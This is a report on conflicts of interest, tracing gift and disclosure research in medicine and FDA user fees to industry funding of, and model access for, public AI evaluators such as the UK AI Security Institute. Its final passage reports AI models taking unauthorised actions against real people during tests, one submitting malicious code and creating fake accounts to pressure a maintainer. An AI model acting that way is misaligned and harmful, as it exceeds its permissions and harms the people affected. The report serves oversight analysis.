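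The trainee doctors in the 2001 survey were also more likely to approve of cheap gifts than expensive ones, and whether a gift was educational made little difference. Judging gifts by price would be reasonable if the danger came from greed, but it offers little protection if cheap gifts create a sense of obligation. All 13 trainees who considered industry lunches inappropriate had eaten them anyway.

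### Getting a hearing

A gift might also work by winning the expert's time and attention, which the giver then uses to persuade the expert with arguments. If so, gifts should lead to more or better meetings, and they should have little effect if the giver never gets to speak to the expert.

There is some direct evidence that donations improve access to legislators. In an experiment by Kalla and Broockman, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told a random selection of the offices that these members were donors. Those offices were more willing to meet them, according to a summary from the Scholars Strategy Network, although the members were ordinary people and not wealthy donors whom the legislators already knew.

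It isn't clear why the offices did so. Broockman and Kalla, quoted in ThinkProgress' *Campaign donations buy politicians, according to science*, said that officials might have hoped to raise money from the visitors, or expected donors to be better informed or more likely to vote. In a later experiment, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom of information requests to local governments in five American states and found no evidence that donors received better access. The law requires officials to handle such requests, whereas a congressional office is free to turn down a meeting, so donations may matter only where officials have a choice.

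Attention can't be the whole explanation, because some gifts seem to work without it. The Swiss sales representatives who handed out toothpaste did not have longer meetings or present more products, yet they sold more. A small trial in Minneapolis tested free drug samples without a sales pitch by randomly assigning some of 29 trainee doctors access to a cabinet of samples. *Sample Availability May Affect Residents' Medication Choice*, in Psychiatric News, reports that companies stocked the cabinet but their representatives could not speak to the trainees in the clinic. Trainees with access were more likely to prescribe expensive versions of drugs, according to the trade magazine MM&M. The trial doesn't isolate gratitude either, because the samples may have been convenient or familiar, and about half of the trainees had met representatives elsewhere.

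### Feeling that one has earned it

Doctors train for years on long hours and modest pay, often while in debt. Some may see a gift as overdue compensation rather than a favour. This account mainly explains why conscientious people accept gifts in the first place, and predicts they will be more willing to do so when thinking about their sacrifices.

Sah and Loewenstein, in *Because I'm Worth It*, tested this with 301 trainee doctors in a survey they described as being about quality of life. A control group of 60 immediately rated how acceptable various gifts and other benefits from industry were. Another 120 first answered questions about their working hours, sleep, salary and debts. The remaining 121 answered those questions and then said whether they agreed that stagnant salaries and rising debts justified taking gifts, before giving their ratings.

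In the control group, 21.7% found gifts acceptable, compared with 47.5% of trainees who had been thinking about their sacrifices and 60.3% of those who had also read the suggested excuse. These percentages make the shift look larger than it was. The average score on the underlying five-point scale rose from 2.86 to 3.13 to 3.44, so many trainees probably moved from just below the midpoint to just above it.

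Most trainees rejected the excuse when asked about it directly, but the reminders and the excuse had the greatest effect on these trainees. Those who agreed with the excuse found gifts acceptable whichever version of the survey they saw. The comparison is imperfect because reading the excuse early in the survey also persuaded more people to agree with it. Still, it suggests that a justification can influence people even if they reject it when asked.

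Sah and Loewenstein measured the trainees' opinions about gifts a few minutes after the reminders. They did not offer the trainees gifts or look at what the trainees prescribed, so their work doesn't establish that a doctor who feels she deserves a gift is more influenced by it. She might be less influenced, since a person who believes she has earned something has less reason to feel indebted.

### Hoping for more

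The most straightforward explanation is that the recipient wants the benefits to continue. If so, a gift should have more influence when the two sides expect to deal with each other again, and when the recipient expects larger benefits in the future.

Malmendier and Schmidt deliberately ruled out future dealings, but they describe earlier experiments by Klaus Abbink and colleagues in which future dealings were possible. In these games, one player could bribe another to do something that harmed all the other players. Repeated contact kept the bribery going, while rotating staff or adding a risk of punishment significantly reduced it.

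The company valuation experiment included a version of this incentive. Some agents knew that their client could reward them afterwards with up to $10 of "future business". Only 17% of them endorsed the client's valuation unchanged, compared with half of the agents on a fixed fee, but most of the others suggested a valuation even more favourable to the client. They made up about 56% of the agents hoping for future business, against 28% of those on a fixed fee (calculated from the reported percentages). Each group had only about 19 agents, so these figures are very imprecise. The prospect of more work seems to have affected what agents told their clients, but their private estimates did not differ significantly from those of other agents.

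Hope of future income fits the prescribing evidence less well, because speaking fees were not associated with clearly larger differences in prescribing than cheap meals were. This motive is more plausible when one company controls a large benefit, such as a job or access to a product the expert's work depends on.

### Gifts to an employer and long relationships

In most of these experiments, the person who made the decision received the gift. When the gift goes to that person's employer instead, some of the explanations apply more easily than others.

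The entitlement that Sah and Loewenstein studied requires a personal benefit, because the recipient is being repaid for her own sacrifices. Staff of an underfunded institute might reason similarly about what their institute deserves, but Sah and Loewenstein didn't test that. It is also uncertain how far reciprocity extends to institutions, since none of these laboratory studies measured whether an employee feels indebted for a gift to her employer. Computing credits that arrive under a contract may create little sense of obligation, but an evaluator may feel quite indebted to a company engineer who works through a weekend to fix her access.

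The hope of future benefits can influence an evaluator, whether the benefits would go to her or to her institute. She may want a job at the company, or she may want her institute to receive the company's next model. In the second case she gains no money, and she can tell herself that staying on good terms with the company protects the institute's work.

Attention and one-sided judgement don't require a personal gift. A company that helps an evaluator set up its tests has many chances to explain how it sees the results. The agents on a fixed fee leaned towards their clients after representing them in a single session, with no gift and no prospect of further work.

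Long relationships may also make small favours more powerful. The Swiss toothpaste helped sales only where the representative and the buyer already knew each other. In *Immaterial and monetary gifts in economic transactions*, Kirchler and Palan repeatedly bought ice cream and kebabs from the same sellers after either tipping or complimenting them. The sellers responded to both with bigger portions. Tips had a larger effect, but it stayed the same over time, while the effect of compliments grew with each visit. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found that personal acquaintance made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence against an effect of long relationships because their agents and clients had known each other for only a few minutes.

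## Does disclosing a payment correct its influence?

Institutions usually respond to a conflict of interest by asking the people involved to disclose it. Members of the UN panel on AI must declare their interests, and doctors are supposed to do the same when they publish research. Disclosure is popular partly because it is easy and lets everyone keep their existing arrangements. But it leaves the gift, the relationship and the hope of future work in place, so it can correct their influence only if it changes somebody's behaviour.

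Disclosing a payment could correct its influence in three ways. People who receive advice could give it less weight. Advisers could take more care to be fair because they know others will be looking for bias. Finally, companies and experts could avoid deals that would look bad in public. Laboratory experiments have mostly tested the first two. The laws that make drug companies publish their payments to doctors are a better test of the third.

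### Advice about a jar of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment, and Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the full results. The 147 participants, all Carnegie Mellon University students, were either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each one for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, the adviser wrote a suggested value, which the experimenter passed to a randomly chosen estimator.

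Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error, and nothing if they were more than $5 off. In one group, advisers were paid on the same scale, so both sides wanted an accurate guess. In the other two groups, advisers earned more the further the estimator overshot, from $1 for an overestimate of between 50 cents and $1 to $5.50 for one of more than $5. In one of these two groups, a note in large bold type under each suggestion disclosed how the adviser was paid. In the other, estimators did not know how the adviser was paid. Participants were paid for one round, drawn at random.

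The jars were worth $18.16 on average. The table gives the averages for each group.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
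| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with a conflict privately valued the jars at about $17 whether or not the conflict was disclosed, but they suggested values $4 higher when it was. The gap between the adviser's suggestion and the estimator's guess was also wider after disclosure, at $7.64 instead of $5.17. That increase of about $2.50 was too small to offset the extra $4 of exaggeration, and it could have been due to chance. Estimators who knew of the conflict made significantly larger errors. They earned about a fifth less than those who did not know, and their advisers earned about a quarter more, though both differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

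One flaw in the experiment was that students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth. The average guess in the disclosed group was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses missed by more. Cain tried to correct for this by recalculating everyone's earnings as if the jars had been worth what the advisers without a conflict thought. On this measure, disclosure cut estimators' earnings from $1.89 to $1.42, a statistically significant fall.

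A second experiment by the same team, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), used a more familiar task. Its 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers had tax valuations and the prices of similar homes nearby. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers wrote their disclosures by hand. On average, advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000.

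*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports an experiment in which disclosure did lead estimators to discount the advice significantly, and the discounting made their guesses more accurate. But the advice had worsened by more than they corrected for, so they still earned less than estimators who did not know about the conflict.

### Why advisers exaggerated more

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount her advice may inflate it to compensate, which they call strategic exaggeration. Or she may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which they call moral licensing.

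The researchers tested each explanation separately. In the test for strategic exaggeration, many of the advisers who changed their advice after a disclosure made it more biased. A smaller group toned it down, apparently because they expected listeners to dismiss an obvious exaggeration, but there were too few of them to improve the advice on average. The evidence for moral licensing was more consistent. Participants judged it less unethical to give misleading advice if a disclosure came first.

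These results may not apply fully to experts. The advisers in the experiments deliberately gave figures higher than their own estimates of what a jar or house was worth. An expert with an unconscious bias believes her own advice, so she has no reason to exaggerate it. Disclosure might still make her check her reasoning less carefully, but the experiments did not test that. They are stronger evidence that listeners correct too little than that disclosure makes honest experts' advice worse.

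### Why listeners correct too little

To discount advice properly, a listener needs to know how far a conflict of interest has shifted it, which a disclosure seldom reveals. For example, an estimator who learns that her adviser profits from high guesses still doesn't know whether to subtract $2 or $10 from the adviser's figure.

The adviser's number also acts as an anchor, even if the listener knows it is unreliable. Cain describes an experiment, conducted with Moore, in which 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States. The students first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The warnings had no significant effect, and students' answers stayed close to the suggestions.

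Sometimes a disclosure makes the adviser seem more trustworthy. A patient may take it as a sign of honesty, or assume that a doctor paid by companies must be a leading expert. Many patients accept that conflicts could affect doctors in general, but few can imagine that conflicts affect their own doctor.

A listener who becomes suspicious may still follow the advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain put 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh into pairs of strangers. In each pair, an adviser recommended one of two dice, each with its own list of prizes, and a chooser then picked one. In a pilot study, 98% of people had preferred die A, but most advisers could win a prize only if the chooser picked die B. Some of these advisers had to disclose this in writing, and others had to keep quiet about it. Choosers could see both lists of prizes and chose in front of the adviser.

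When an adviser with a conflict recommended the worse die, 53% of choosers took it if they did not know about the conflict, compared with 81% if the adviser disclosed it. Choosers who were told trusted the advice less, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable about refusing. Once both people know that the adviser will lose out if the chooser refuses, the disclosure works rather like a request for a favour. Refusing can also feel like an accusation of dishonesty, which the same researchers explored further in *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018). When the prizes were worth more than twice as much, disclosure raised compliance from 36% to 82%, so small stakes do not explain the result.

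The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict. In a third experiment, choosers read about the conflict in a private note from the researchers, and 52% of those who received bad advice followed it, compared with 84% when the adviser made the disclosure. In the first experiment, 53% of choosers who didn't know about the conflict followed bad advice. The comparison between experiments is rough because the prizes differed slightly, but it suggests that the private note removed the pressure without making people any better at rejecting bad advice.

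This pressure matters most when people meet face to face, such as when a minister has to answer an adviser. Someone who reads a declaration of interests at the end of a report has no reason to feel it. Letting people decide in private or change their minds later also reduced the pressure.

Disclosure has had better results in some experiments. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results disagree and that feedback, penalties and professional norms may prevent the perverse effects. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. The objection seems fair for fields such as medicine, where patients rarely find out whether the advice was biased. However, they are defending a position that Cain helped to establish.

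### Publishing every payment

The United States has run the largest trial of disclosure. In 2010 Congress passed the Physician Payments Sunshine Act as part of the Affordable Care Act, creating Open Payments, a register of industry payments to doctors and teaching hospitals. Reporting began in August 2013, and the government first published the data in September 2014 on a website where anyone can look up a doctor by name. In 2021 the register expanded to include nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other clinicians.

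Each entry gives a payment's value and purpose. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, runs the register. For 2026, companies must report any payment of $13.82 or more, and smaller ones once a recipient's total for the year exceeds $138.13, according to CMS's *Data Collection*. CMS can fine companies that fail to report, but it told Congress that it had imposed no such fines in the 2025 financial year. The law doesn't limit what companies may pay.

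The Open Payments register for 2025 contains 17.07 million records worth $14.67 billion. Research accounts for $9.50 billion of this and ownership stakes for $1.25 billion, according to PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* (2026). The remaining $3.92 billion is general payments, which include meals, travel and speaking fees. CMS put general payments at $3.33 billion for 2024, so they grew by about 18% in a year, before adjusting for inflation. Disclosure may have slowed this growth, but after twelve years it has clearly not embarrassed companies and recipients into ending the payments.

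### Prescribing after disclosure laws

Several states passed disclosure laws before the federal government did, and researchers have compared doctors in those states with doctors in neighbouring ones. Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair studied Maine and West Virginia and concluded that the laws had a negligible effect on prescriptions of brand-name statins and antidepressants. The results depended on which neighbouring state they used for comparison. HealthExec's *AIM* reports that brand-name statin prescribing in Maine fell by less than one percentage point relative to New Hampshire but by 5.3 points relative to Rhode Island. In West Virginia it rose by 0.26 points relative to Kentucky and fell by 2.62 points relative to Delaware.

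Maine and West Virginia, however, published only combined totals, so readers could not tell what a particular doctor had accepted. A doctor who worried about her reputation therefore had little reason to change her behavior. These null results are weak evidence about the effect of a register that names people.

A stricter Massachusetts law, in effect from July 2009, required companies to report payments of $50 or more to named recipients. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) used insurance claims to compare doctors in counties along the state's border with doctors just across it. Brand-name prescriptions in Massachusetts fell by 46% to 54% for statins, 50% to 56% for antidepressants and 31% to 32% for antipsychotics, according to Medical Xpress' *The impact of disclosure laws on prescription patterns from companies that pay* (2020). Generic prescriptions also fell, but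 by less. Because makers of generics do not usually pay doctors, the researchers suggest that doctors became more cautious about prescribing in general.

Disclosure alone does not convincingly explain falls this large. In the blood-thinner study, payments of all kinds raised prescriptions by 23% over three years, so eliminating every payment would have cut prescriptions by about 19%. Statins and antidepressants could respond more strongly, but a law that only publicises payments should not halve prescriptions. The fall in generics could also mean something else was reducing prescriptions in Massachusetts at the time.

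Chao and Larkin studied the same law in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, using data on 262 drugs and 5,730 doctors in five states. They also found a significant fall in brand-name prescriptions, mainly among doctors who had previously prescribed many of them. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, which seems to summarise an earlier draft, put the fall at about 4% and reported no significant change among the doctors who received the most from companies. A 4% fall fits much better with what researchers know about the effect of payments.

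Both studies face a more basic problem: the Massachusetts law also banned gifts and restricted meals. Doctors may have prescribed fewer brand-name drugs because companies bought them fewer meals, regardless of whether the payments were disclosed. King and Bearman's study of the uptake of four expensive new psychiatric drugs across the country supports this possibility. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that uptake was significantly lower in states that regulated drug marketing. According to a later summary of their work, gift bans reduced uptake more than disclosure alone.

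The federal law contains no gift ban, so its effects are easier to attribute to disclosure. *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's physician payments sunshine act on branded statin prescribing* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared doctors in New Hampshire, New York and Rhode Island with doctors just across the border in Massachusetts and Vermont, where state laws already required disclosure. New prescriptions of brand-name statins fell by 7% among the newly covered doctors, and by 15% among the third whose prescribing had cost the most. Generic prescribing hardly changed. This is the best evidence that disclosure can reduce the influence of payments, although Massachusetts's rules on meals were amended during the study period, which could have affected the comparison.

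The Sunshine Act's later extension to nurse practitioners and physician assistants had a much smaller effect. Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications by advanced practice providers*, analysed about 1.25 million clinicians and found that the share of generics in the newly covered group's prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points more than in the comparison group's. They call this "likely clinically insignificant". Brand-name drugs made up about 13% of the newly covered group's prescriptions by then, so the change represents a little under 2% of them. Many of those drugs would have had no generic alternative, and only about half of these clinicians took industry payments, so this near-zero result doesn't rule out a larger effect on the prescriptions that payments might have influenced. The two groups were also already on slightly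 different trends, so the researchers had to adjust for this.

In both the Massachusetts study by Chao and Larkin and the federal study of statins, prescribing fell before anyone published the payments, so the drop could not have come from patients using the data to discount their doctors' advice. Either doctors became more careful once they knew publication was coming, or they and the companies cut back on payments.

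### Fewer lunches, but not fewer large fees

Payment data suggest that companies and doctors did cut back, mainly on small payments. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) tracked payments for meals and travel from four large drug companies between 2012 and 2019. After the federal law took effect, the number of doctors receiving meals in states without an earlier disclosure law fell by nearly 900 a year relative to neighbouring Massachusetts or Minnesota. Spending on travel did not change significantly.

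The same team reached a different conclusion about travel in *From symbolism to substance* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025). They credited the Massachusetts law with cutting travel payments by 44% and found no clear effect from the weaker laws in Maine, Minnesota and West Virginia. They estimated the 44% indirectly, using Maryland, which had no law of its own. When the federal law took effect, travel payments in Maryland fell by that much relative to those in Massachusetts, and the researchers inferred that the Massachusetts law had already produced the same reduction there. Their earlier paper compared Massachusetts with four neighbouring states over a longer period and found no such difference, so the 44% may reflect conditions in Maryland more than the effect of disclosure.

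Other researchers found that payments became more concentrated. According to the literature review in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), Chen and colleagues found that public disclosure laws reduced payments to doctors who accepted less than $100 and increased payments to those who accepted more. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2017) reports that the heaviest prescribers still received high consulting and speaking fees after national disclosure.

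This pattern makes sense if doctors weigh the embarrassment of a public record against the value of the payment. A doctor may turn down a $15 sandwich to avoid an entry in a federal database but still accept a few thousand dollars for a talk. Cheap meals do influence prescribing, so cutting them helps. But disclosure seems to have had the least effect on the companies' closest relationships with doctors.

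### When disclosure helps

Disclosure has the best chance of working when the adviser can avoid the conflict. A doctor, for example, can decline a company's lunch and still practise medicine. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that public disclosure in other fields, such as health and safety warnings, has also brought benefits more often by changing how those who must disclose behave than through readers' reactions. But people may avoid the disclosure rather than the conflict, for example by restructuring a deal so that the rules no longer cover it. Avoiding the conflict is also harder for a public evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its unreleased model, because it can't easily turn down that access.

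Comparing sources also helps readers. In one experiment in the 2011 paper, people who received advice from a single adviser with a conflict hardly discounted it, even after a disclosure. They gave it less weight if they also heard from an adviser without a conflict, but only when they received both pieces of advice together, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the advice was clearly biased. Competition may also help. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, reports a version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concludes that disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Neither remedy is available if a company lets only one outside body test a model.

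Finally, someone other than the person receiving the advice may act on the disclosure. An employer can bar a doctor with large speaking fees from the committee that chooses a hospital's drugs, so that each patient doesn't have to work out what the fees mean. Loewenstein and colleagues cite experimental work by Church and Kuang suggesting that disclosure works better when people can penalise biased advisers. Disclosure also helps researchers. Much of the evidence that a cheap lunch affects prescribing, including many of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues reviewed, depends on public payment records such as Open Payments.

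Good evidence supports the claim that disclosure rarely corrects bias, in the sense that readers seldom adjust advice by the right amount. But the federal disclosure law probably did reduce prescribing of brand-name statins, at least for a while, so it is too strong to say that disclosure changes nothing. The claim that disclosure makes advice worse rests on experiments in which people knowingly misled strangers for money, and nobody has shown that it holds for doctors or AI evaluators. Having AI evaluators list their funders on a checklist can therefore be useful, but mainly if the evaluators are free to refuse the money or someone with authority over them reads the list.

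## What happens when a public evaluator depends on industry for money, computing and access?

Industry support may determine how many people a public body employs, which tests it can run, or whether it can examine a product at all. The longest-running example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has charged companies for reviewing their medicines since 1992. Researchers have studied how these fees affected the speed and safety of its decisions.

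### User fees in drug review

In the late 1980s the FDA typically took two years or more to review a new drug. Companies and many patients, particularly people with AIDS, wanted faster decisions. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which charged companies a fee for each application plus annual fees. A full application now costs more than $4 million, and fees cover well over half the cost of the agency's drug reviews.

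In return, the FDA agreed to decide on most standard applications within 12 months, a target it later cut to 10, and on most priority applications within six. Either an approval or a rejection meets the target. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates new targets with the industry's trade associations. No single company can withhold its fee, but these negotiations give the industry a regular say in how the agency works.

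The fees also affected what the FDA looked for. For the first decade, the law let the agency use them to hire people to review drug applications, but not to monitor drugs for harm once patients were taking them. Congress loosened this restriction in 2002 and again in 2007.

Supporters of the fees argue that they increased the FDA's capacity without buying favours. Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, found that reviews became faster as the agency gained staff, and that it mattered little whether fees or taxes paid for the staff. This is good evidence that a staff shortage had slowed reviews. It also suggests that Congress could have used taxes to speed up reviews just as much, without letting companies take part in the negotiations.

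Faster approval benefits patients by getting useful drugs to them sooner. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that quicker access under the fee law saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients lost at most about 56,000 years to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. That comparison favours the fees, though it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

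The evidence on safety is less reassuring. *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals* (Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2014) compared drugs approved before and after the fee law. In up to 16 years on the market, about 27 in every 100 of the later drugs received a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, or were withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 21 in every 100 of the earlier drugs. But many other things changed between the two periods, and the FDA may have become more willing to issue warnings.

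*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drug approvals bunched in the weeks just before a review deadline. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines as for drugs approved at any other time, and the odds of a later black-box warning were 4.4 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the true ratio for withdrawals could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8.

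FDA staff disputed the study's data. Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), and records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines were cutting short the final stage of deliberation. The comparison group included drugs that missed their deadlines and took even longer to review, which weakens the objection that drugs approved near a deadline were riskier to begin with because difficult drugs take longer.

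None of this research shows that the FDA favours companies because they pay, though such favouritism would be hard to detect when every applicant pays. The more likely problem is that the agency agreed to deadlines in exchange for the money, and some reviewers ran out of time. A tight deadline would have the same effect on an agency funded entirely by taxes. The closest equivalent for AI evaluators is the time between when they receive a new model and when the developer releases it. Congress can change the FDA's targets, which are public, but an AI developer chooses its own launch date.

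### The Alignment Project

AI companies don't have to pay the UK institute such a fee, so any money they give it is voluntary. The best-documented example is the Alignment Project, a fund for research on how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic was among the first backers, and Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, offered up to £5 million in computing credits.

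The fund grew to more than £27 million in February 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft joined. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about 21% of the total, nearly half of the £12 million added since the launch, and equivalent to most of the US centre's $10 million in annual public funding.

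The companies' combined share is unclear because the government did not give amounts for Microsoft or Anthropic, or say whether the total includes Amazon's credits. If it includes them at full value, OpenAI and Amazon alone account for up to 39% of the fund. The fund also gets money from British public bodies, the Canadian and Australian governments, charities and investors.

The money goes to outside researchers, not the institute's own testers. In the first round, more than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed and 60 projects won grants, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT, who are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists at Stanford, who are trying to make model training more predictable. The institute offers up to £1 million per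 project, and occasionally more.

Donors have no part in the selection process that the institute describes. Its staff assessed every application and shortlisted 101, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals. OpenAI therefore has no obvious way to steer a grant to a particular researcher. It is more likely to influence research by choosing what kind of work to support. Alignment research could improve a donor's own products and is unlikely to embarrass it. A company has much less reason to pay for a hostile investigation of its latest model. If donations make up a large share of an institute's research money, more of that money will go to subjects that donors like.

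One potential conflict in the programme involves a non-profit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board and founded LawZero, which received one of the first grants. This isn't evidence of favouritism, because the board guides the fund's overall direction and the institute credits others with choosing the projects. But recusal is meant for ties like this, and the institute did not say in its announcement whether advisers stand aside when their own organisations apply. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind, which is not listed among the fund's backers.

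The donations could still affect the institute indirectly. Its scientists mentor the researchers, and ministers have presented the project as one of its main achievements. David Lammy, then Deputy Prime Minister, called the support of OpenAI and Microsoft "invaluable". If the institute found something alarming in an OpenAI model, it would be reporting on a company that the government had publicly thanked. There is no evidence that the donations have softened a finding, and the institute's testing budget would not change if a donor stopped giving.

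Some outsiders would prefer the institute to stay out of this kind of work for other reasons. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that it should avoid overstretching its technical staff, for example by becoming a research funder. A separate grant-making body could manage the companies' donations, which would give the evaluator one less reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

### Help with the tests themselves

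Companies do contribute to the institute's own testing, mostly in kind. Anthropic and OpenAI gave its security researchers in-depth access to their models, as well as non-public tools and details of how their safeguards work, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The institute doesn't mention cash or computing credits for this work. It is also unclear whether developers charge it for running their models, which could be expensive in a long test.

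An ordinary customer can't buy this kind of help. A commercial model may refuse to answer a question about making a pathogen even if it could answer correctly, so testers need a version that doesn't refuse to measure its knowledge. American developers frequently give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). Testers of the safeguards themselves also benefit from knowing how they work, because otherwise they spend much of their time guessing.

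The US centre and the evaluators in the EU, Canada, Japan and Singapore have not announced a company-backed fund like the Alignment Project. That is weak evidence that they receive nothing from companies, since press releases can easily omit free computing or an engineer's time. The Alignment Project's accounts list the Canadian and Australian governments as donors.

Some tests require very little from developers. Adan and colleagues describe a joint test of ten languages in 2025, in which Singapore's institute ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on its own testing platform. The UK institute has also built its own testing software, Inspect, which it gives away and other governments use. But having its own tools doesn't help an evaluator get access to unreleased models.

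The dependence runs partly in the other direction too. The UK institute wants both to inform governments about risks and to help developers fix weaknesses, and its tests before release have uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A company that shut the institute out would lose free advice from some of the best testers in the field. This gives evaluators some bargaining power. It also means that they help to improve the products they judge, much as an accounting firm might advise a company on its finances and then audit them. (Companies and evaluators also exchange staff, which creates separate problems.)

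### What is public about the access agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements in August 2024, each a memorandum of understanding with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the agreements as a framework for access to major new models. By May 2026, when three more developers signed agreements, the renamed centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

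The centre had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI policy. The developer therefore doesn't have sole control over the terms, because the government can reopen them when the administration or its policy changes.

According to NIST, the agreements cover tests before and after release, allow testing on classified systems, and support voluntary improvements by companies. NIST's announcement omits the details that matter most for independence: how much notice a company must give before releasing a model, how long the centre has for its tests, whether the company may review a report before publication, and who decides if the two sides disagree about what to publish.

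Without those terms, outsiders can't tell why the centre has published nothing about a model. It may have found nothing worth reporting, it may have agreed to keep the results private, or officials may have held the report back. All three are plausible at an agency that had recently paused at least some of its publishing and, according to ABC News, had no permanent leader in November 2026.

A newer arrangement is even harder to assess. The Trump administration issued an order asking companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing these models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Security may justify keeping some test methods secret, but it is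 harder to see why the rules on notice and publication should be secret too.

### How the UK institute lost access

The UK institute's voluntary arrangements can end quickly, as the interruption in the autumn of 2026 showed. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that it restricted to approved partners, without first giving it to the UK institute to test. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Comparable American organisations received access.

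On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported the White House's request to withhold new models from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also covered these three models.

The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, asked for a US review before the UK AI Security Institute's tests. An American official explained the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The aim was to secure American systems before foreign partners saw the models, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

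By 11 October the administration had changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption is usually given as 17 days, counted from Politico's report, but the reversal became public 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. The reversal allowed American companies to share their models with the institute but didn't require them to.

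The timing might lead a suspicious reader to a more troubling explanation, that Anthropic was punishing the institute. In July, the institute discovered that AI models had taken unauthorised actions against real people during its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. About five weeks later, Anthropic withheld the model's successor.

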